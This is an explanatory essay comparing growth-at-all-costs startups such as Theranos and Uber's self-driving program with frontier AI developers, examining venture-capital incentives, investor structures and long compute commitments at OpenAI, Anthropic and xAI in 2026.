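# Which Lessons from Growth-at-All-Costs Startups Apply to Frontier AI Developers

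## What did growth at all costs mean, and what lessons did it leave?

Growth at all costs is a business strategy in which a company puts the speed of its expansion ahead of profit, compliance with the law and safety. Technology startups made it familiar in the 2010s, when investors gave them enough money to run at a loss for years while they took over a market. Several became household names, but some also harmed people who had never agreed to bear the risk. The usual examples are Theranos, which sold blood tests that did not work as advertised, and Uber, whose experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also expanded very quickly on outside money, and critics often group them with these startups. Whether the comparison holds depends on what caused the earlier failures and how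 many of those causes are present again.

### Speed, and who pays for it

Growth at all costs is closely related to a strategy with a better reputation, which LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the entrepreneur Chris Yeh named in their book *Blitzscaling*. A company that blitzscales "prioritizes speed over efficiency" and accepts a real risk of ruin to reach a dominant size before its rivals. The reasoning rests mostly on network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it, so whichever company gets big first tends to stay ahead. Hoffman and Yeh attached conditions, which the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly set out in a sceptical essay, *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley's favorite growth strategy*. The market must be very large, the advantage of size must last, the company needs a cheap way to reach customers, and its margins must be high enough to make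 a profit eventually. Hoffman's example was PayPal, which in 2000 was growing 5% a day while it absorbed the 3% card fee on every payment. Once it had the users, it could charge businesses, and eBay bought it for $1.5 billion.

PayPal was gambling with its investors' money. Blitzscaling strictly requires no more than that, because it sacrifices efficiency and the owners bear the loss if the bet fails. Growth at all costs goes further, because a company that skips a safety check or a licence shifts some of the risk onto customers and bystanders. In practice, a company can easily slip from one to the other. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, had said that a taxi service run by ordinary people in their own cars "would be illegal", but he announced one the day before his rival Lyft launched its version. By 2015, on O'Reilly's figures, Uber had raised $7.3 billion and Lyft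 $2 billion. Sidecar, which had the idea first and asked regulators for permission, had raised $35.5 million and was going out of business. O'Reilly concedes that ride-hailing might never have got past the bureaucracy if everyone had behaved like Sidecar.

Startups pay for this kind of expansion in funding rounds. In each round the company issues new shares and sells them to investors, and the price per share multiplied by the number of shares gives the company's valuation. Suppose investors pay $10 million for a fifth of a young company, which makes the valuation $50 million. Two years later the company has grown, and new investors pay $50 million for a tenth of it, which makes the valuation $500 million. The new shares have reduced the early investors' stake from 20% to 18%, but on paper it is now worth $90 million. They receive cash later, when a larger company buys the startup or its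 shares list on a stock exchange. Meanwhile the startup spends more than it earns, so before the money runs out the founders must find somebody willing to pay a higher price than last time. Rapid growth is the easiest reason to give new investors, and a delay for safety testing makes the pitch harder.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos at 19 and promised blood tests from a finger prick instead of a needle and vial. Devin's Digest's *Theranos and the Sycamore Fire* (2025), drawing on the appeal court's opinion, recounts that by the early 2010s the company claimed it could run fast, accurate and affordable tests on a single drop of blood. Investors put about $945 million into the company on that promise, and its valuation reached around $9 billion, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Elizabeth Holmes, fondatoarea Theranos, va fi transferată din închisoare* (2026).

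Theranos did have a machine, called the Edison. InvestmentNews' *Ninth Circuit affirms Elizabeth Holmes conviction in $452M Theranos fraud case* reported from the trial record that only 12 of the 300 tests the company developed ever ran on it. Theranos ran other general chemistry tests on modified commercial analysers bought from other manufacturers. Former employees testified that the Edison kept failing its quality-control checks, in which a laboratory tests samples with known values to see whether the machine gives the right results. Investors heard none of this and believed they were buying into a device that could already do hundreds of tests.

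Meanwhile, Theranos was selling tests to the public at counters inside Walgreens pharmacies, most of them in Arizona. This made its conduct worse than a fraud on wealthy investors alone. Neither the customers nor the doctors who read their results could tell which machine processed the blood or how often it failed.

Federal inspectors visited Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, late in 2015. On 25 January 2016 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which certifies clinical laboratories in the United States, sent the company a list of deficiencies. One of them, as CMS restated in a later letter, put patients in immediate jeopardy. The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016) quotes the regulatory definition of that phrase, which is that a laboratory's failings have caused, are causing or are likely to cause serious injury or death and need correcting at once. Of the five serious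 deficiencies, three concerned the people running the tests and their supervisors, one concerned the laboratory's analytic systems, and the gravest concerned haematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting. Only 95 of more than 17,000 American laboratories had a deficiency of that kind in haematology, by the count in Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. The affected work included prothrombin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots. Doctors use it to set doses of blood thinners, so an error can lead to a bleed or a stroke.

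G2 Intelligence's *CMS Issues Deficiency Letter to Theranos* reported the company's reply that the inspection was months old, that the jeopardy finding did not cover the whole laboratory, and that none of the findings applied to its Arizona laboratory, which by then processed over 90% of its tests. The reply was fair about the scope of the inspection, but it did not show that the Newark results had been right. On 18 March, CMS told Theranos that its submission was not credible evidence that it had corrected the problems, and proposed to revoke the laboratory's licence and ban its owners from the business for two years (Dark Daily, 2016).

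Kingshuk Das voided two years of Edison results after Theranos appointed him laboratory director, according to Telecare Aware's *Theranos' denouement*. He later testified that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use", Courthouse News reported. Doctors had the chance to act on the results before he voided them.

A jury convicted Holmes of three counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, all over what she had told investors. Balwani, the company's president, was convicted at a separate trial. Judge Edward Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months and Balwani to 155. In *USA v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, the sentences and an order to repay $452 million. The Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's challenge in October 2026 (Field, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes's term is now 123 months because of a change in the sentencing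 guidelines. The company had dissolved in September 2018.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

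| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
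| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency begins, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; warning sound and start of a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software mishandled their data. Each time it changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for people doing so.

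Two systems could still have braked hard, and one was Uber's own. Its designers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. If the car could still avoid the crash afterwards, it braked up to a fixed limit. If not, it sounded a warning and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

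The other system was Volvo's, a standard feature that detects pedestrians and brakes automatically. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems could not run together because their radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo then simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain also suggested that the system could have helped. Perhaps more telling, the incompatibility proved fixable. When Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which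 braking command took priority, and left the Volvo system on.

With neither system able to prevent a crash, the operator had to. She was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about one second before impact. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. They also noted that people are reliably bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, a tendency known as automation complacency, and that Uber had done little to counter it. The car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anybody had ever reviewed hers. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan.

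Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the system's behaviour. It then gave both jobs to a single operator. The company said a new tablet had made the note-taking simpler, and the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road.

That last decision is the clearest link between the crash and a strategy of growth, but the record doesn't support a much stronger claim. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture; Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired; and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. According to the record, Uber removed one safeguard for the sake of growth, after it had already given up several others for technical convenience.

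### Five lessons

Commentators have drawn many morals from cases like these. Five of them are specific enough to test against frontier AI developers.

1. Investors who live off rare large wins reward speed over care. A fund that expects most of its companies to fail has little use for one that grows safely and stays small.
2. Founders whom nobody can overrule remove the internal check. Holmes held a majority of the votes at Theranos, so her directors could object but could not outvote her.
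3. Firms grow in the gap before rules apply. Arizona did not ask Uber to apply for permission before it tested automated cars on public streets.
4. Claims that outsiders cannot check get believed. Theranos's backers put in hundreds of millions of dollars on the strength of what Holmes told them about the Edison.
5. Correction comes after the harm, through employees, the press and the courts. Uber restored the second operator and the Volvo's brakes once somebody had died.

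The two cases do not support these lessons equally well. Kalanick resigned under pressure from Uber's investors in June 2017, a few months before Uber cut the crew to one and nine months before the Tempe crash, so the crash does not support the lesson about founders. Theranos fits the lesson about rules poorly, since federal laboratory standards already covered its work and inspectors eventually enforced them. Only Theranos involved a lie to investors. The lesson about correction leaves out government investigators, who were responsible for much of the correction in both cases.

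A more basic difficulty is that Theranos and Uber's testing in Tempe are famous because they went wrong. Startups that had domineering founders, impatient investors and thin regulation but harmed no one get little attention, and there may be many of them. Estimating how often growth at all costs leads to disaster would require counting the disasters in a large group of startups that followed it and comparing the result with startups that did not. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the night Herzberg died, so the crash reveals little about the rate of such deaths, just as the earlier trips had revealed little about the danger. Looking only at successes creates the same problem. O'Reilly called blitzscaling "survivorship bias masquerading as a strategy" because its advocates point to PayPal and ignore the hundreds or thousands of companies that spent heavily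 and failed.

Case studies can show a mechanism in detail, including who made a decision, what they knew, and which safeguard disappeared as a result. Researchers can then look for the same mechanism in an AI company. Finding it would be a reason for concern, but it would not establish how likely a disaster is.

### Which AI developers are still startups

In December 2026, OpenAI is the only one of the five best-known American developers that is a startup in the sense described above, a private company funded by successive rounds of investment. It has a nonprofit foundation at its head. Anthropic was also a startup until 19 November, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. It sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market listing on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*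 (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It still resembles a startup in some respects. Its revenue was 47% higher in the third quarter than in the second, while an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million.

xAI no longer stands alone. It belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which raised $75 billion in its own listing in June. Google and Meta are mature public companies with large advertising businesses, and they can pay for AI research out of profits in a way that Theranos and Uber never could. Even so, Google had announced plans by the middle of the year to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted.

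## Why do venture investors reward risk-taking?

Venture capitalists manage funds that buy stakes in many young companies and must return cash to their backers within about ten years. The backers are mostly large institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published figures from one institution that had invested in many funds. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns, and the most successful funds made more losing investments than the others. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) argues that this pattern, known as power-law returns, leads venture capitalists to push founders into bigger gambles than the founders would choose for themselves.

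### Twenty companies

Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of 20 companies, and each company can follow one of two plans. The careful plan has a 50% chance of returning $30 million to the fund, and the risky plan has a 5% chance of returning $500 million. Either plan returns nothing if it fails.

| | Careful plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average return from each $10m stake | $15m | $25m |
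| Average return from all 20 stakes | $300m | $500m |
| Chance of at least one win | Almost 100% | 64% |
| Chance that the fund recovers its $200m | 94% | 64% |
| Chance that any one company fails | 50% | 95% |

The 64% is the chance that at least one of the 20 risky companies succeeds, 1 − 0.95²⁰, assuming their outcomes are independent. The fund prefers the risky plan because it returns more on average, despite a 36% chance of losing everything. The backers can accept that risk because the fund is a small part of what they own. An endowment that invests in ten such funds holds 200 of these bets and can expect about ten wins.

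The venture capitalists have another reason to prefer the risky plan. They typically collect 2% of the fund each year as a fee and 20% of its profits, but they do not share its losses. Switching from the careful plan to the risky one triples the fund's average profit, from $100 million to $300 million. It more than triples the venture capitalists' average share of the profits, from about $20 million to about $74 million, because only the backers lose money when all 20 companies fail.

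A founder has only one company, and so faces a 95% chance of failure. The founder has usually put most of their wealth and several years of work into it. Broughman and Wansley cite an estimate that about three quarters of founders receive nothing when their investors cash out. Many sensible people in that position would choose the careful plan.

### What founders get in return

Venture capitalists therefore have to persuade founders to take risks, and they do so partly through the type of share they buy. Preferred stock entitles them to recover their investment from a sale before founders and employees receive anything. Broughman and Wansley calculate the effect for a startup that needs $20 million. With a cautious strategy, the startup is equally likely to end up worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, an average of $33 million. With a risky strategy, it has a 50% chance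 of being worth nothing and a 25% chance each of being worth $50 million or $150 million, an average of $50 million.

If each extra dollar matters less to the founder than the one before, and everybody holds ordinary shares, the founder is better off with the cautious strategy because it pays something in all four cases. If the investors instead take their $20 million first, the cautious strategy pays the founder only in the two best cases. The risky strategy also pays the founder in two cases, and it pays more in both.

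Preferred stock leads the founder to choose the gamble, but it also makes the founder's position riskier. The founder's stake is worth $30 million on average, yet in this calculation the founder would swap it for a guaranteed $12.75 million. Investors can make up some of the difference by letting the founder sell some shares for cash at the next funding round, keeping the founder on as chief executive when the company struggles, and arranging a soft landing if it fails, such as a sale to a larger company that wants to hire the staff. In the same example, a chance to sell $2 million of shares if the first stage goes well raises the guaranteed amount the founder would accept to about $15.2 million. This costs the investors nothing on average, because they buy the shares at a fair price.

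Neither side can easily write its promises into a contract, so Broughman and Wansley call the arrangement an implicit bargain. The bargain depends on the venture firm's reputation among founders. Founders Fund, led by PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, has said that it will not replace founders. Benchmark, an early investor in Uber, sued Kalanick in 2017 over his conduct there, and one founder responded that he would not raise money from Benchmark.

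### The people outside the bargain

Now suppose the risky plan also has a 10% chance of causing $150 million of harm to outsiders, and nobody compensates them. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and here it averages $15 million per company. Because the fund does not pay it, the risky plan still returns the fund $25 million, against $15 million for the careful plan. For society as a whole, the risky plan is worth only $10 million ($25 million minus $15 million), which is less than the careful plan. Across 20 companies, the fund would gain an extra $200 million on average and outsiders would lose $300 million.

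The harm in this example is an assumption that does not follow from Broughman and Wansley's model. They define a high-risk strategy as one that makes a company's returns more volatile. Selling below cost to win customers and spending ten years on a fusion reactor both fit that definition, but neither necessarily endangers the public. The lesson about care therefore also depends on the claim that investors who want volatile returns end up encouraging companies to skip safeguards.

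### Monitors or gamblers

For about thirty years, the standard account of venture capital, which followed the economist William Sahlman's 1990 work, described investors as monitors of founders rather than promoters of risk-taking. In this account, investors know less than the founder about the product and the founder's abilities before they invest, and afterwards the founder might slack off or spend their money on perks. Investors protect themselves by paying founders mostly in shares, funding the company in rounds that last one or two years so that they can refuse the next one, taking board seats and, if necessary, replacing the founder. Some of these scholars noticed that the founder's shares rewarded gambling, but they expected the investors on the board to restrain it. If they were right, a company with powerful investors should be more careful.

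Broughman and Wansley offer good evidence that venture capitalists' supervision of founders has weakened. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of startups with boards controlled by venture capitalists after the first major funding round fell from 37.3% to 10.1%. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founding chief executives lost the job within forty months, while about 15% of companies first funded between 2004 and 2014 had replaced the founder within four years.

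A simpler explanation is that a large inflow of money made venture funds compete for founders, who prefer to be left alone. Broughman and Wansley ask why the funds did not just offer a higher price for the shares. They answer that a higher price leaves the founder holding more of a very uncertain asset, whereas job security and early cash reduce the founder's risk. That is plausible, but their model is an illustration and does not show how much of the change the bargain explains. They chose the numbers to make a supervising investor and a founder-friendly one almost equally attractive before any early sale of shares, and they accept that there may be several causes.

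Researchers also cannot observe what venture capitalists tell founders in private, so they rely on public advice and the conduct of funded companies. Zenefits, an insurance startup, comes closest to showing how pressure for growth could lead to broken rules. Its chief executive, Parker Conrad, planned to have 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014, and Lars Dalgaard, the Andreessen Horowitz partner on his board, told him to aim for five times as many. Zenefits let people without licences sell insurance, including some who had failed the exam, until regulators in Washington State, where this is a felony, opened an investigation. In 2015 Conrad sold $10 million of his shares, months before the public learned that he had created software to help employees skip compulsory training. It is not clear that the board knew about the software when he sold. Dalgaard had demanded more salespeople,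 but that is not the same as demanding that they sell without licences.

A lawsuit over Good Technology, which made security software for mobile devices, gives a better view of how investors reason. In March 2015 its board rejected an offer of $825 million because it expected a stock-market listing to value the company at $1 billion or more. The listing never happened, and six months after the offer the company sold for $425 million, of which ordinary shareholders received $40 million. Some of them sued, and the judge refused to dismiss their claim before trial, citing evidence that the directors' financial interests had made them "more risk-seeking than a loyal fiduciary". The parties settled for $52 million. In an email disclosed in the case, a colleague reassured one of the venture capitalists on the board that "it only takes a few great wins to make a great fund". The email supports the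 claim that investors gamble on a few very large successes, though in this case ordinary shareholders lost out.

### Who picks the winners

O'Reilly objects to the same investors for a different reason. He thinks their money determines which companies survive before customers have had much say. He wrote in 2019 that investors, "awash in cheap capital, anointed the winners" in ride-hailing. Uber and Lyft were each spending 55% of net revenue on driver incentives, passenger discounts, sales and marketing, and could offer rides at prices taxis could not match. He thinks slower growth in the market might have left drivers with more of the money and given older companies time to catch up, although he admits that nobody can know. If he is right, a cautious company may not only grow slowly but also run out of money while a rival with richer backers takes its customers, as happened to Sidecar.

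O'Reilly (2024), in *AI Has an Uber Problem*, extended the argument to AI developers. He accepted that training large models is expensive, but wrote that investors who put in billions expect a hundredfold return. He blamed the race for capital for bad behaviour that had already occurred, such as OpenAI's reported training on copyrighted material from pirate sites. He also worried that large technology companies, which supplied much of the money, would pick a few winners before smaller firms had time to experiment.

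O'Reilly's comparison with Uber is weaker than his title suggests. He distinguishes using capital to buy customers from using it for research, factories and rockets, as Tesla and SpaceX did, and he approves of the second use. Much of an AI developer's spending goes on training models, so at least part of it is legitimate by his test. He also suspects that the leading developers can satisfy their investors only by crushing the competition. That fits the Uber pattern better, but he offers it as a possibility, based on reporting about Anthropic's operating margins.

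In a reply to O'Reilly's earlier essay, Hoffman and Yeh agreed that staying small and growing slowly suits some markets, but argued that society needs companies that grow large quickly, because these transform industries and create value for customers and employees as well as investors. They have a point, because delaying a good product also hurts people. O'Reilly conceded this about Code for America, a nonprofit his wife founded that helps governments clear old criminal records automatically. People whose records stay on file find it harder to get jobs and housing.

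Hoffman's advice is less convincing about danger. As Broughman and Wansley recount, he tells founders to "let fires burn" and deal first with whichever one would damage or kill the business soonest. PayPal followed this rule when it absorbed the cost of credit card fraud and put off dealing with illegal transactions until there were more of them. Hoffman does say that a first product should embarrass its makers without leaving them "ashamed or indicted", and he acknowledges that synthetic biology needs tighter risk management. But his rule ranks dangers by the threat they pose to the company, so a danger that would injure other people without threatening the company ranks last.

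### Customers, courts and careful companies

The model omits several things that could make the careful plan more attractive to the fund. It includes an investor's reputation among founders but not a company's reputation among its customers. O'Reilly reports that passengers and drivers who saw Uber as amoral began to leave it, and that Lyft gained market share as a result. In the 20-company example, suppose carelessness drove away enough customers to cut the chance of a win from 5% to below 3%. The average return would then fall below $15 million, and the fund would choose the careful plan out of self-interest. Customers can exert this pressure only if they can see the carelessness, and people who bought blood tests from Theranos could not see it.

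Liability could discourage risk-taking if venture funds expected to pay for the harm. Broughman and Wansley doubt that company law does much to limit it, because American courts rarely second-guess a board's choice of strategy. People a startup injures can sue it, but a failed startup has no money left to pay them, and some harms appear only after the investors have sold their shares.

Venture investors have also funded many companies that harmed nobody. In 2023 the research firm CB Insights listed more than 1,200 venture-backed private companies worth over $1 billion each. Broughman and Wansley draw their examples of rule-breaking and misconduct from about a dozen companies, and they allow that blitzscaling may be a responsible strategy for many startups. Google, one of the most successful venture investments, needed very little blitzscaling. It raised $36 million before its stock-market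 listing and was highly profitable by then. O'Reilly attributes its growth to a better product and business model.

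## Does the money behind AI developers push the same way?

Some of it does. Venture funds still back the leading AI developers, but in 2026 most of the new money came from technology companies, state-owned funds, large asset managers and the stock market. Not all of these investors profit from speed as a venture fund does. A stronger source of pressure may be the long contracts for computing power the developers have signed, often with companies that also own shares in them.

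### Where the money comes from

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion of it, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Individuals invested about $3 billion through their banks, Verdict reported. In November OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had wanted up to $30 billion at $1.5 trillion, according to two investors who spoke to Reuters (CNA, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*).

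Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026) and went public in November. Demand for the shares was nearly seven times the supply, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The company set the price at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78. The banks running the sale used their option to buy more shares, raising the total from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and its co-founders received the rest. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, according to Anthropic's closing statement (2026).

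xAI raised $20 billion in its last private round, including $3 billion from the Saudi AI company Humain. Humain expected to exchange its stake for shares in SpaceX once the two companies merged, Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) noted. xAI now draws on SpaceX's money.

Several investors own parts of more than one developer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
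|---|---|---|---|
| Investment firms | SoftBank, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund, Coatue, T. Rowe Price | Altimeter, Sequoia, Coatue, ICONIQ, T. Rowe Price | Valor, Fidelity |
| Technology companies | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Nvidia, Cisco |
| State-owned or state-backed investors | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | GIC and Temasek (Singapore), MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | Humain, MGX, Qatar Investment Authority |
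| Public shareholders | None yet | Since November 2026 | Through SpaceX, since June 2026 |

Google and Meta don't need investors to agree to a new funding round before they train a model. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, and Meta made about $60 billion. They still have reasons to hurry. For example, a rival's AI assistant could draw users away from Google's search engine. But they can postpone a model without running short of money, and a serious accident would put their existing profits at risk.

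### Less room for a large win

The twenty-company example worked because a single success could return fifty times the investment. A gamble that returns either fifty times the investment or nothing breaks even if it succeeds 2% of the time. If success returns only three times the investment, the gamble has to succeed a third of the time to break even.

People who bought OpenAI shares in November 2026 are much closer to the second position. O'Reilly thought AI investors expected a hundredfold return, but for these buyers to make that much, OpenAI would have to be worth $125 trillion. The world economy produced $118 trillion in 2025, according to a World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Even a tenfold return would require OpenAI to be worth $12.5 trillion.

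Earlier investors did buy at prices that allowed very large gains. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $300 billion in March 2025, according to *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (The Energy Mag, 2026). At $852 billion, a stake bought in October 2024 is worth more than five times its original price on paper, before allowing for the new shares OpenAI has issued since. Investors with such stakes could lose a lot in a disaster and have no stock market on which to sell, which should make them more careful about safety than a fund with a $10 million stake in an unknown startup. But they also want OpenAI to grow fast enough for a successful listing.

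Owning shares in two rivals could also reduce the pressure. If OpenAI delays a model and its customers move to Anthropic, a fund such as Sequoia loses on one holding and gains on the other. An investor in that position would lose relatively little if both companies slowed down together. It is unknown whether any such investor has privately argued for a joint slowdown.

### Suppliers that own shares

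A strategic investor is a company that invests partly to sell to, buy from or learn from the firm it funds. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If Microsoft earned 25 cents of profit on each dollar of that contract, it would make $7.5 billion, so it could lose its whole investment and still make a profit, as long as Anthropic paid its bills. An ordinary investor would need the shares to rise. A supplier can therefore afford to fund expansion that an ordinary investor would think too expensive.

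Anthropic's listing followed the same pattern. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of the shares reserved for technology companies, AMD bought $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron bought $1 billion each, and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $500 million. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) noted that several of them would also profit if Anthropic's expansion increased demand for their chips and cloud services. Some of the purchases, including Google's, fulfilled earlier promises. Amazon was not among the seven buyers, but The Tech Portal reported that Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

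Suppliers do not necessarily benefit from a careless launch, however. They gain mostly from the amount of computing power their customers buy, and a cloud provider earns the same from a chip whether its customer is training a new model or testing an old one for dangerous behaviour. If Anthropic keeps paying while it delays a release, Amazon's cloud revenue doesn't fall. Suppliers therefore have reason to want larger models and wider use, but little reason to want a safety test skipped.

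Amazon's investment in OpenAI is an exception. Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of the $50 billion depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. These terms directly reward OpenAI for moving quickly. OpenAI postponed its listing anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* connected the postponement to mounting safety risks, while Nairametrics presented it as giving the company more time to raise private money.

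After an accident, a supplier's shares could lose value while its customer cut back on orders. If governments responded by restricting the training of large models, other developers might order less too. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle rely on OpenAI as a major customer, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. That dependence gives them good reasons to care about OpenAI's safety, but also a reason to oppose a long halt.

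The seven companies have little formal power at Anthropic because the shares they bought generally carry no votes. Their commercial power is harder to measure. Google sells Anthropic chips and cloud capacity, owns part of it and competes with it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also sells Anthropic computing power and competes with it, but has no known stake. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, according to the filing excerpt in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Once all of that computing power is available, the payments will be about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year.

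### Money from governments

Sovereign investors are state-owned funds, and their aims may be political as well as financial. MGX, a state-backed technology investor in Abu Dhabi, took part in both of OpenAI's 2026 rounds and in Anthropic's round in May. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led both of Anthropic's private rounds in 2026. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and xAI named both the Qatari fund and MGX as investors in January 2026. State money was also important to the earlier startups. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund put $3.5 billion into Uber in 2016.

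A sovereign fund can usually wait longer for its money than a venture fund. It may also value things that never appear in a share price, such as early access to models, data centres on its own territory and influence with the companies and governments that control the technology. Shortly before MGX's investment in November, OpenAI agreed to supply ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026) reported that the models would use computing infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates and that the agents would work on production, refining and trading. A state that has both deals would gain from rapid deployment even if the shares did badly, though it would also bear more of the harm if the agents failed in its oil industry. The timing does not show that one deal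 depended on the other.

In a July 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, obtained by WIRED, Amodei argued for accepting investment from the Gulf. He wrote that the region had at least $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money. He accepted that the investments would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that it would be difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He wanted the investors to have a purely financial role, but recognized that the prospect of money in later rounds could give them some soft power over the company.

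The memo is better evidence about the need for capital than about the wishes of Gulf states. Amodei described Anthropic setting aside its own objection because its rivals could raise money from people it would have preferred to avoid. He did not describe an investor asking it to lower its standards. Sidecar's experience had shown what could happen to a company with less money than its competitors. The stock market has since given Anthropic another source of capital, so it should be able to refuse a Gulf investor more easily than in 2025.

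### Bills that arrive during a pause

A compute commitment is a long contract to pay for chips or cloud capacity, often whether or not the customer uses them. Developers sign these contracts because data centres take years to build and other companies want the same chips. Suppose a developer earning $5 billion a month pauses a new model for safety work, and customers who wanted the model take $1 billion a month of business to a rival.

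| $ billion a month | No pause | Pause, compute bought as needed | Pause, compute paid for in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Compute | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Other costs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Profit or loss | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

If the developer buys compute as needed, a pause raises its profit for a while because it saves more on training than it loses in revenue. Under a fixed contract, it loses the same revenue but must still pay for compute, its largest expense.

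By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, almost entirely for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the following year, according to The Tech Portal. Mint put the total at $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030, and mentioned contracts worth another $150 billion to $175 billion that have no fixed dollar commitment. Anthropic cannot easily get out of most of these commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) recounts that Reuters, using an earlier draft of its IPO filing, found that Anthropic could not cancel, or would owe regardless of use, about 80% of a $518 billion total.

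*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's obligations with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. The Los Angeles Times reported that two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

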